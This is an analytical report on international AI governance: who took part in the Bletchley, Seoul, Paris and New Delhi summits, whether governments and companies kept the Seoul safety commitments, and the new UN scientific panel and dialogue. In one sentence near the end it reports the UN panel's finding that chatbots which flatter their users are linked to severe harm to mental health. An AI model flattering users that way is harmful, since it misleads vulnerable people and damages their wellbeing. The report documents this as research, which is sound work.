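The French government opened up more of the preparation. In late 2024 the organisers consulted the public and expert organisations online. They also set up a steering committee and working groups that included civil society, academics and companies alongside governments, an arrangement known in the field as multistakeholder. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) judge that the impact of these groups varied and that access to the main event was restricted.

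Konstantinos Komaitis gave a harsher account in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025), written as the summit ended. He reported that civil society organisations found it extremely hard to get a ticket. He also said that governments didn't engage directly with other participants on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second, and that the final text reflected input from governments alone. This is one observer's view, but it is consistent with EU member states having approved the text four days before the summit opened.

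Paris was much more open to governments than Bletchley. The French expected more than 90 countries, over three times as many as in 2023. Civil society gained access mainly in the months before the summit and at events around it. A co-organiser of one such event, a symposium on participatory AI, wrote in a Deccan Herald opinion piece that the real discussions in both Britain and France had happened on the margins. The discussions there may have been better, but in Paris they came too late to change the declaration.

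### New Delhi and the day for leaders

India then opened the summit itself to the public. The official count is 600,000 participants, but other estimates are much lower. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute mentions reports of 70,000 people on the first day and 250,000 over five days, as well as 300 side events. Even the lowest of these estimates far exceeds attendance at any earlier summit in the series.

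The Indian government also set up working groups and expert engagement groups, and it accredited events that others organised before the summit. Civil society groups made good use of these opportunities. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, describes a joint project in its *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*. It and the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, began talking to the government in March 2025, eleven months before the summit, and ran seven preparatory events on four continents.

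Their main event, on 17 February, was an official satellite of the summit and had over 400 participants from more than 55 countries. The organisers report that 40% of participants came from civil society, 13% from government and 10% from industry. The largest regional groups were from South Asia (31%), North America (22%) and Africa (18%). The project also contributed to two of the expert groups, where it says it helped shape companies' voluntary commitments on AI in many languages. By its own account, it had some access to drafting, but only for company-led commitments. Google and Amazon were among the sponsors of its event.

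Access was much more restricted two days later, on 19 February, when the Prime Minister spoke to an audience that included heads of state and the chief executives of large technology companies. Hickok and colleagues write that the organisers did not allow civil society to attend that day, and Alondra Nelson made the same complaint. The whole summit drew more than 20 heads of state and delegates from over 80 countries, according to Fortune (2026).

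The published rules didn't mention civil society. Gaurav (2026) reported in *India AI Impact Summit Day 4 to be invite-only* that the organisers would admit only invitees and registered delegates with valid badges. They also closed the expo to the public for the day to spare visitors inconvenience from the restrictions. This is a plausible reason to keep out crowds, but a weaker one to keep out the few dozen people who could have represented civil society. Some activists may have had valid badges and been admitted.

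Even the guests with the best access had little time to speak. Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI were among the executives with slots of five to twelve minutes, according to a Bloomberg report in The News. They may still have had more influence than a panellist with ten minutes in a side room, because they were in the building with the heads of government and could continue a conversation over dinner.

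### Who organised the 793 events

Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, tried to measure who controlled the programme by analysing 793 public events in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026). He found that government bodies, including national agencies and the IT departments of states such as Goa and Telangana, helped organise about 40% of them. Multinational companies and industry associations accounted for 35%. If the two groups' events don't overlap, about 200 remain for everyone else, including independent universities, charities and unions.

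Gupta also searched the programme for keywords. He found words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" throughout, while "human rights", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of the high-level plenaries. The chief executives had their own roundtable, but he found no equivalent for labour leaders, human rights defenders or marginalised communities.

Gupta's figures are useful but rough. He published them the day before the summit opened, so they describe only the planned programme. He doesn't explain how he classified events with several organisers, and he seems to count some technical and academic institutions as part of government, which may raise the government's share. He calls the keyword search rough, and speakers can discuss discrimination in a session with "growth" in the title. He is also a critic of the Indian government.

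Another limit has the opposite effect. He gives every event the same weight, so a plenary with twenty heads of state counts the same as a minor panel. Weighting the events by audience or prominence would probably have raised the share for governments and large companies.

### The four summits on the levels of access

The following table shows how far civil society got at each summit.

| Summit | Attending | Speaking | Setting the agenda | Drafting the declaration | Deciding |
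|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | By invitation, about 18 organisations | Yes, at roundtables | No, consultation began after the objectives were public | No | No |
| Seoul | By invitation, about 5 organisations | Probably, but briefly | No sign of it | No sign of it | No |
| Paris | Side events, with few places at the main event | Mostly at side events | Partly, through the steering committee and working groups | No, by Komaitis's account | No |
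| New Delhi | Open to all, except on 19 February | Yes, at many sessions | Partly, through working groups and accredited events | No sign of it, though some helped with company promises | No |

Since 2023, hosts have let far more people attend and speak, and have let some influence part of the programme. They have given almost no one access at the two highest levels. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but still largely exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. Several of these authors have first-hand experience because they helped to organise the satellite event in New Delhi.

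A host can show a draft to outsiders, or let them propose a session for ministers, without giving them a vote. A defender of the summits could fairly argue that the last column will always read "No" because only governments can commit governments, but that argument applies only to deciding, not to drafting or the agenda.

The levels also show little about which parts of civil society take part. A think tank with an office in Washington and a group of people who have lost their benefits may both count as civil society, but the think tank is much more likely to know that an expert group exists. Affected communities did not clearly have a place of their own at any of the four summits.

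### Visas, money, dates and notice

An invitation only helps people who can get there. The organisers of the New Delhi satellite event paid for 52 civil society leaders to travel, most of them from the Global Majority (the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East). Many would probably not have come otherwise. Gupta reported that some hotel rooms in Delhi were reaching $6,000 a night. That price was extreme and most visitors didn't pay it, but small charities struggle to afford even much lower prices.

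A summit in Geneva may be harder still to attend. Alanoca and Okolo point out that the city is one of the world's most expensive and that many participants will need visas, and they want the organisers to support those who need help most. They give no figures for visa refusals, so it is hard to say how many people would be affected. A refusal or delay does most harm to small organisations, which may have nobody else to send.

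Dates can also keep people away. The New Delhi summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* reports that China sent no delegation because of the holiday, though this claim rests on a single source. China still endorsed the declaration. Governments can negotiate by correspondence and sign from home, but researchers and campaigners who miss the week of the summit usually have no other way to take part.

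How much notice people get matters for the same reason. Hickok and colleagues complain that the routes for taking part change with each host and are often unclear, which leads to last-minute efforts to involve people. A large company can send someone from its policy team at a week's notice, while a charity may have to apply for a grant first. The summit series has no permanent secretariat to publish a timetable or explain how to send in comments, so groups have to start again with every host.

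Local groups don't need a visa, but they may have more to fear from criticising their own government at a summit it hosts, and travel funding doesn't address that fear. Gupta links Indian civil society's sparse participation to shrinking freedom for human rights groups. In Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas, one of its senior directors, described shrinking civic space in India and constant harm to marginalised communities affected by AI.

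### Would two tracks help?

The most detailed proposal for reorganising the guest list is a January 2025 policy memo by Velasco and colleagues. Its 30 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and two people from Google DeepMind, note that they don't all agree with every recommendation. They propose splitting the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, roughly what the British called frontier AI. Track 2 would be for a wider group and would explore how advanced AI can serve the public interest, along with its broader effects on society.

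Countries would qualify for Track 1 based on criteria such as their AI capabilities, the developers under their jurisdiction, their expert talent and their regulation. The memo's tentative list has 15 countries and the EU. It includes China, India and the United Arab Emirates but no country from Africa or Latin America. The leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers.

The members of Track 1 would also set their own agenda, choose future hosts from among themselves and form a steering committee that could propose countries for Track 2. The host would set the agenda of Track 2 and could also invite countries to it. Any political declaration would come mainly from Track 1, though Track 2 could produce other results.

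Velasco and colleagues argue that a small group reaches concrete agreements more easily, and that no other forum is devoted to the most capable systems. In their view, the summit needn't duplicate broader institutions such as the UN, where countries with fewer resources already take part. They accept, however, that a selective group may look elitist, that it will be hard to agree on fair criteria, and that separating advanced AI from the rest may create artificial divisions.

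The second day at Bletchley had two tracks. The smaller one produced the plan for testing models, which the organisers thought they could not negotiate with China present. This supports the case for using a small group on sensitive subjects. But the larger track, with ministers from all 28 countries, backed the scientific report, which has arguably lasted better as a shared reference than the testing plan. So a broad group can also produce something concrete if its task is clear.

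The proposal would probably protect the focus on advanced AI. A host that wanted to talk about investment or culture could do so in Track 2 without taking time from Track 1. This would have helped the people who regretted that safety got less attention after Bletchley.

But it would considerably disadvantage everyone outside Track 1. On the five levels, they could attend, speak and influence an agenda that the host controls, but they would have no part in the main declaration. The criteria favour countries that build advanced AI over countries that may be harmed when it fails. Switzerland is not on the tentative list, so it could not have bid for the 2027 summit. Barbados has no leading developer and would be in Track 2 at best. Yet its Prime Minister wants AI laboratories to pay for the damage their agents do, a demand that concerns the most capable systems, which are the subject of Track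 1.

Civil society would fare worse than these governments. The memo calls its perspectives essential and recommends open working groups like the French ones as one way to include them, but civil society has no reserved place in Track 1. Companies have one because they develop the systems. If the purpose is expertise, independent researchers who test those systems also have a strong claim, and they have less reason to play down what they find. People with complaints about older automated systems, such as those that decide on benefits, would not clearly fit either track.

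Hickok and colleagues instead propose "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. This would avoid confining civil society to discussions that have no influence on decisions, but they don't explain who would choose the civil society members or how large the group could become. Some discussions should stay small. When governments compare ways to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, they have good reason not to do it in front of several hundred people.

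As the memo stands, Track 1, the smaller group, could ignore Track 2 entirely. Two tracks would be easier to defend if Track 2 had some formal power over Track 1. Track 2 participants could choose a few of their own to sit in Track 1, put a limited number of items on its agenda and see the draft declaration while there was still time to change it. Track 1 could keep its security sessions closed and leave the final decision to governments, but it would have to give a written reason for rejecting a proposal.

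## What the AI summits produced and whether promises were kept

Who gets to see a draft declaration only matters if the summit changes what people do afterwards. So far, governments have mostly issued declarations, companies have made promises about their own conduct, and a few institutions that governments launched at the summits have continued since.

### Declarations

At Bletchley, governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI's risks and to develop policies in their own countries in response. They would collaborate "as appropriate" and accepted that their approaches might differ. They also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety, according to the text the UK government published. They set no deadlines and promised no money. These promises are hard to break, since nearly any AI policy would keep them. But governments mostly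 kept the promises that outsiders could check. They met again in 2024, scientists wrote a joint report, and several countries set up testing institutes that work together.

Ministers in Seoul agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning the points at which a model's capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the example of a model that helps someone build biological or chemical weapons. This commitment is probably the most specific promise governments have made in any summit declaration, and there is no sign that they have kept it. The Paris and New Delhi declarations contain no such thresholds, and each company still sets its own. China signed at Bletchley and in Paris but not in Seoul, as Ritchie and colleagues note.

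The United States and the UK refused to sign the Paris statement, apparently for opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. The American government gave no comparable explanation, but Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

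A year later both countries signed in New Delhi, evidently because the declaration committed them to little. It has a short section on each of the summit's seven themes, and in most of them the signatories only "take note of" something, such as a charter on access to AI resources or a platform for copying successful uses of AI in other regions. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", which governments had used nearly twenty times at Bletchley. On safety, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and appropriate policy frameworks.

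Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech at the summit. Nothing in the declaration conflicts with his position. Nolan also points out that the signatories called for fair access to AI but avoided the fact that a handful of countries and companies hold the computing power, data and know-how.

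Ashley Casovan of the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, was more positive. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, she describes more emphasis on international cooperation than she had expected and a clear change of tone from 2025. That may matter to diplomats, even if the text is not binding.

The number of endorsers rose from 88 to 91 in the days after the summit because Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The embassy's list of 89 includes Bangladesh but neither of the other two, so officials probably compiled it after Bangladesh joined and before the others did. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) counts 89 countries and the EU, and adding the UN's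 agricultural fund also brings that total to 91.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in Seoul, are much more specific than any of the declarations. Each promised that before the Paris summit it would publish a safety framework, which is a policy for finding, measuring and controlling severe risks from its most advanced models. Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA) signed later. The British government last added names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

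The table summarises the commitments' eight clauses, using the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

| Clause | What the companies promised | How far they limited the promise |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks before deploying it, and before and during training | They assess risks during training, and use outside evaluations, only "as appropriate" |
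| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain them and monitor how close a model is | They choose the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" |
| III | To explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, including by securing unreleased models | They choose the measures |
| IV | To set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it | They judge whether the remaining risk is low enough |
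| V | To keep investing in their ability to do all this | They named no amount |
| VI | To keep to clauses I–V and assign people and resources to the task | They decide what is sufficient |
| VII | To be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments | They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and compliance | They need only explain how outsiders take part "if at all" |

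Clause IV contains the strongest promise, that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below the thresholds. But the same company sets the thresholds, arranges the tests and decides whether the model has passed. The companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they didn't specify who would do so. They may also change their approach later, as long as they tell the public and give their reasons.

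### How many companies kept their word

Several groups have tried to check whether companies kept their promises. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives a separate count. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, looked at how far companies had put their frameworks into practice. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) relies partly on the companies' survey answers. The most thorough study is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who graded the frameworks themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

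| Who counted | Companies covered | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society tracker cited by the ITU | The 16 original signatories | Had the company met the commitments by the Paris summit? | 6 fully, 4 partly, 6 not |
| METR, late 2025 | All 20 signatories | Has it published a safety framework for severe risks? | 12 yes, 6 no, 2 published something else |
| *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* | All 20 signatories | Has it published a safety framework? | 12 yes, 8 no |
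| Future of Life Institute, November 2025 | 5 signatories with frameworks | Has it put the framework into practice? | 2 substantially, 1 in progress, 2 unclear |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 signatories with frameworks | How well does the framework meet 65 criteria from risk management? | Median score of 18% |

The two counts of all 20 signatories agree except on how to treat IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six companies have no framework in either count: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Inflection AI from the United States, Mistral from France and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. The other 12 published one, which was the easiest part of the promise. NVIDIA published its framework late, as an earlier copy of METR's list has only the other 11.

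Stelling and her colleagues did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They took their 65 criteria from a scheme that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Two researchers divided the criteria between them and scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every one. Two others then reviewed all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting what others already do.

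The researchers graded what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do, and deliberately chose a stricter standard than the Seoul text. The scores therefore do not mean that the companies kept 18% of their promises. The researchers also had to judge vague wording. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

Still, some findings bear directly on the Seoul clauses. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is the subject of clause II. Most relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions an outsider could check. On clause IV, ten of the twelve did fairly well at setting out who decides whether a model goes ahead and on what basis, but most were noncommittal about pausing, using phrases such as "may consider". Measures against loss of control were the weakest safeguards, with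 a median score of 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Those descriptions may reflect the state of the science honestly, but they are hard to reconcile with a promise to keep such risks below a threshold.

xAI's record shows how far a framework and a company's conduct can diverge. In July 2025 it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. In cyber evaluations, Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds in the company's draft framework. The final version, which came out in August, no longer had those thresholds. Yet xAI is one of the two companies listed as having substantially implemented their frameworks in the November indicator, which cites the companies' own survey answers for this. Self-reporting is evidently a poor way to check this kind of promise.

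### Later changes to the frameworks

xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind made its thresholds less precise and added that it could take its competitors' risks into account when deciding whether to release a model. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for changes like these, although the companies had promised in Seoul to explain changes in their approach publicly. The changes may be sensible corrections, but without an explanation an outsider can't tell.

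In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It explained its reasoning at length, so it kept the promise to be open about changes, but it is much less clear that it kept clause IV, the promise to stop. The companies made no exception for competition in that clause, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping would put a company at a disadvantage. A defender could argue that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead, and that the companies always said their approaches might evolve. The previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. But if each company measures its risks against those of its rivals, standards can fall across the industry even if no one decides to lower them.

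Anthropic's change came too late for Stelling and her colleagues to include it in their scores, and the policy has since reached version 3.4, according to METR. Anthropic still got the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers much more than the Seoul commitments. OpenAI led on risk assessment. Three companies received failing grades, and signing in Seoul was a poor predictor of which companies failed. Mistral, which ranked last, had signed but still had no framework in late 2025, xAI had signed and published one, and DeepSeek had never signed.

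### The New Delhi company commitments

In New Delhi, companies made new commitments rather than building on the Seoul promises. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to improve the testing of their models in languages and cultural settings that developers have neglected. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket among the participants, alongside global companies.

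These commitments are useful to people whom the Seoul text largely leaves out. A model that passes its safety tests in English may fail when someone uses it in Bhojpuri, and a labour ministry needs to know which jobs people are handing over to AI. The commitments are also easy to keep, since no company has to give up a product and Anthropic and OpenAI had already published usage data in 2025.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of it reached the official outcome. Both can be right, because the two promises are worthwhile but don't replace the earlier ones.

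### The safety institutes and their network

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, where companies agreed to support independent testing of the next versions of their models. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement, describes a plan to test models before and after release. The institute and its American counterpart have since tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published some of the results. So companies have honoured at least part of the plan, though testing is still voluntary.

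After the leaders in Seoul endorsed the idea of a network, officials from nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one the AI Security Institute. "Measurement" probably describes the staff's daily work accurately, and a less political name may help keep the United States involved. The new name also suggests a narrower task than the one governments described in Seoul.

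These institutes have lasted because national governments pay for their staff, while a summit has no such budget. But one government can change an institute's purpose by itself, as the UK did when it dropped bias from its institute's remit without consulting the countries that had welcomed the institute at Bletchley.

### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report is the output that can be traced most clearly to a summit. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support it, and the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set its scope. Bengio and his writers would summarise existing research and identify gaps, but they would not do new research or recommend policies. The ban on recommendations makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the findings, but it also means the report contains no recommendations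 that ministers can be criticised for ignoring.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published before the New Delhi summit, is the report's second full edition. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit and the first full edition before the Paris summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and its advisory panel has members from about 30 countries as well as the EU, the OECD and the UN.

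Governments choose their representatives on the panel. The writers, who work under Bengio, decide on the content, and the UK provides the secretariat. The British statement of 2023 provides for "leading AI academics" with the necessary range of expertise, but it includes no open call or procedure for choosing them. Choosing writers informally is quick, and a chair with Bengio's reputation could recruit very good people. However, a researcher who thinks the group lacks some kind of expertise has no formal way to raise it, and people affected by AI have no reserved seats.

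The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also covers the companies' promises. Its November 2025 update reports that at least 12 companies have safety frameworks, but that many of the measures are voluntary and companies often do not connect a model's capabilities with the harm it might do in the real world. The report is useful to a minister who wants an overview, though it summarizes other people's research. The 2026 edition cites reviews by METR, SaferAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

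### From summit promise to law

The safety framework began outside the summits. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Before Bletchley, the British government encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, and seven did. The Seoul commitments then drew on the existing frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Only a few companies had such frameworks before the Seoul summit, where 16 promised to adopt them by a set deadline.

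Legislators in the EU and California have since made the framework part of the law, and Stelling and colleagues compare the two approaches. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

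It isn't yet clear what counts as a violation in California. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break. If a company writes that it "may" pause, it can carry on without violating anything. The European approach deals with this better, because companies cannot simply choose their own criteria. Signing the code is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to meet its duties under the Act in some other way.

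Legislators adopted the summits' choice of which risks to address along with the framework. Companies' frameworks deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour in the most capable models, so people harmed by older systems have to rely on other laws. Civil society had no visible part in drafting the Seoul text, so it had little influence on it. The ideas in that text have gone further into law than those of any summit declaration.

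### What would have happened anyway

The case against the summits is that the leading companies were already acting on safety. Anthropic had a safety framework before Bletchley, and the seven companies that published safety policies before Bletchley had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on those commitments. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, each scored at least 66%, higher than any of the others. So some large companies keep many of their voluntary promises without an international summit.

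The timing of the other frameworks suggests that the Seoul deadline had some effect. By September 2024, four companies had published one and 13 more had promised to, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). A little over a year later there were 12 frameworks, more than half of them announced in 2025, the year of the Paris deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, had not published one.

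This evidence doesn't prove that the summit caused companies to publish their frameworks. Companies that sign are probably more willing to publish anyway, and the EU was drafting its code in the same months, so some may have been preparing for the law. Most likely, the summit made little difference to the three companies whose frameworks were used as a model but led several others to publish sooner, which would still be a real achievement for a two-day meeting.

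Researchers could get better evidence from a company's dated internal drafts, which could show whether work on a framework began before or after the invitation to Seoul. They could also ask staff what reason executives gave for the work. They could compare similar companies that did and did not receive an invitation, though there may be too few for a firm answer. To check whether the summit influenced the laws, they could look for the Seoul wording in early drafts and ask the drafters where it came from.

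The UK's safety institute might well have existed without the Bletchley summit, since the taskforce that became the institute, the Frontier AI Taskforce, was already in place. The scientific report is harder to imagine without the summit, because its standing depends on the governments that agreed there to support it.

### No secretariat and no record

No official body is responsible for checking whether promises were kept. The British government's page on the Seoul commitments records who signed, but anyone who wants to know who complied has to rely on outside groups, each with its own test. Those groups have their own interests. METR came up with the idea of these frameworks, SaferAI helped one signatory write its own, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules. Their work can still be good, and SaferAI published the reasoning behind every score. But a company that scores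 poorly can dismiss the people who graded it, and ministers at the next summit have no agreed score to confront it with.

Companies can also weaken a promise without many people noticing. Stelling and colleagues could trace the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind because both companies revised their frameworks during the study. Nobody is required to keep the old versions, compare them with the new ones or ask for the reasons the companies promised to give. Nobody has the authority to rule on whether Anthropic's revision is consistent with clause IV, either.

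Governments have faced even less accountability. The ministers' shared thresholds did not appear at the Paris summit, which had a new host with a different agenda. By then, new governments had taken office in London and Washington, and no minister had to explain what had happened to the plan.

The scientific report has had a secretariat from the start, and its writers have published something before every summit since Bletchley. They also had British funding and a famous chair, so the secretariat may not be the main reason. Tracking promises would be a much smaller job than producing the report. A few officials could list every summit commitment, store each version of each framework, and write to the signatories some months before the next summit to ask what they had done. The officials would need no power to punish anyone. They could publish the replies, leaving a blank beside the name of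 each government or company that did not reply.

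## The United Nations process and the smaller meetings of 2026

Unlike the summit series, the United Nations process on AI has a written mandate and a secretariat. Governments created it partly because few of them had a say in the existing initiatives. In 2024 a UN advisory body estimated that only seven countries, the members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred countries had joined none. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) repeats this estimate, and Chesterman was the advisory body's principal researcher.

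### A meeting for every state and a panel of 40

In September 2024 the UN's member states promised a forum and a scientific panel on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. The General Assembly set up both on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the Assembly.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days. It is open to every member state and to companies, researchers and civil society. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises existing research in an annual report, which it presents at the Dialogue.

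Governments also fixed seven themes for the Dialogue:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity-building, which means helping countries to gain the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- interoperability, or how well different countries' rules work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
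- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The resolution was a compromise. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records the speeches that followed its adoption. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, stressed capacity-building and said the group had shown "considerable flexibility". Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, put more weight on the panel's scientific independence and on including participants other than governments in the Dialogue.

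The President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors to chair each Dialogue, and at the end they write a summary in their own name. Governments do not negotiate a text, so no country has to agree to anything. The United Nations' *FAQ* explains that the format is deliberate, because it lets every country take part on an equal footing without the constraints of a formal negotiation.

### How the panel got its members

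The British government had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the summits' scientific report without an open competition, but the UN held one. In its *Open Call for Candidates*, the UN looked for people with outstanding expertise in AI and related fields to serve for three years, unpaid and in a personal capacity, so that they represent neither a government nor an employer. The ITU, UNESCO (the UN's organisation for education, science and culture) and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 to the General Assembly.

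This procedure was much more open than the British one, but it was still a search for experts. Someone who knows about AI because an automated system cut off their benefits would probably not have qualified. The work is also unpaid and lasts three years, which suits people who have a salary from elsewhere, such as a university or a company.

The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions and 72 member states not voting. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States, which had asked for the vote, called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its representative said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "regulate or stifle" technologies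 that would decide economic and strategic competition.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who Ukraine's delegate said managed a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not reject one name and accept the other 39. The record contains no explanation for Paraguay's vote against or Tunisia's abstention. Newsday reported that even American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

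Governments had already argued about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts to the panel and some role in guiding how it was run. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments could influence it. Both positions are reasonable, because governments may ignore a panel that takes no notice of them, but scientists and the public may distrust one that governments steer.

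The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a larger role. They help define its questions, review its drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A government that has approved a summary can't easily disown it. But an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, which would be too slow for AI. The UN's AI panel published its first report less than five months after the vote.

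There was wider agreement that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. They may well know things about current systems that nobody outside the companies can find out, so excluding them would have had a drawback too. The British delegate asked the members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The resolution is vague on such matters, and published procedures would help outsiders judge whether the four members had undue influence.

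### What the panel found

The panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can do is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

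The panel argued that access to AI is only part of the gap between rich and poor countries, because a country also needs engineers, infrastructure and capable public services to influence how the technology develops. It also warned that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The co-chairs nevertheless declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's work.

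### What the submissions put first

The UN invited governments, organisations and individuals to send in their views before the first Dialogue, and had received 1,532 written submissions when it closed the call on 30 April 2026. On the form that the OECD (2026) completed, the UN asked respondents to choose up to four of the seven themes as priorities "for urgent action and active engagement by your entity".

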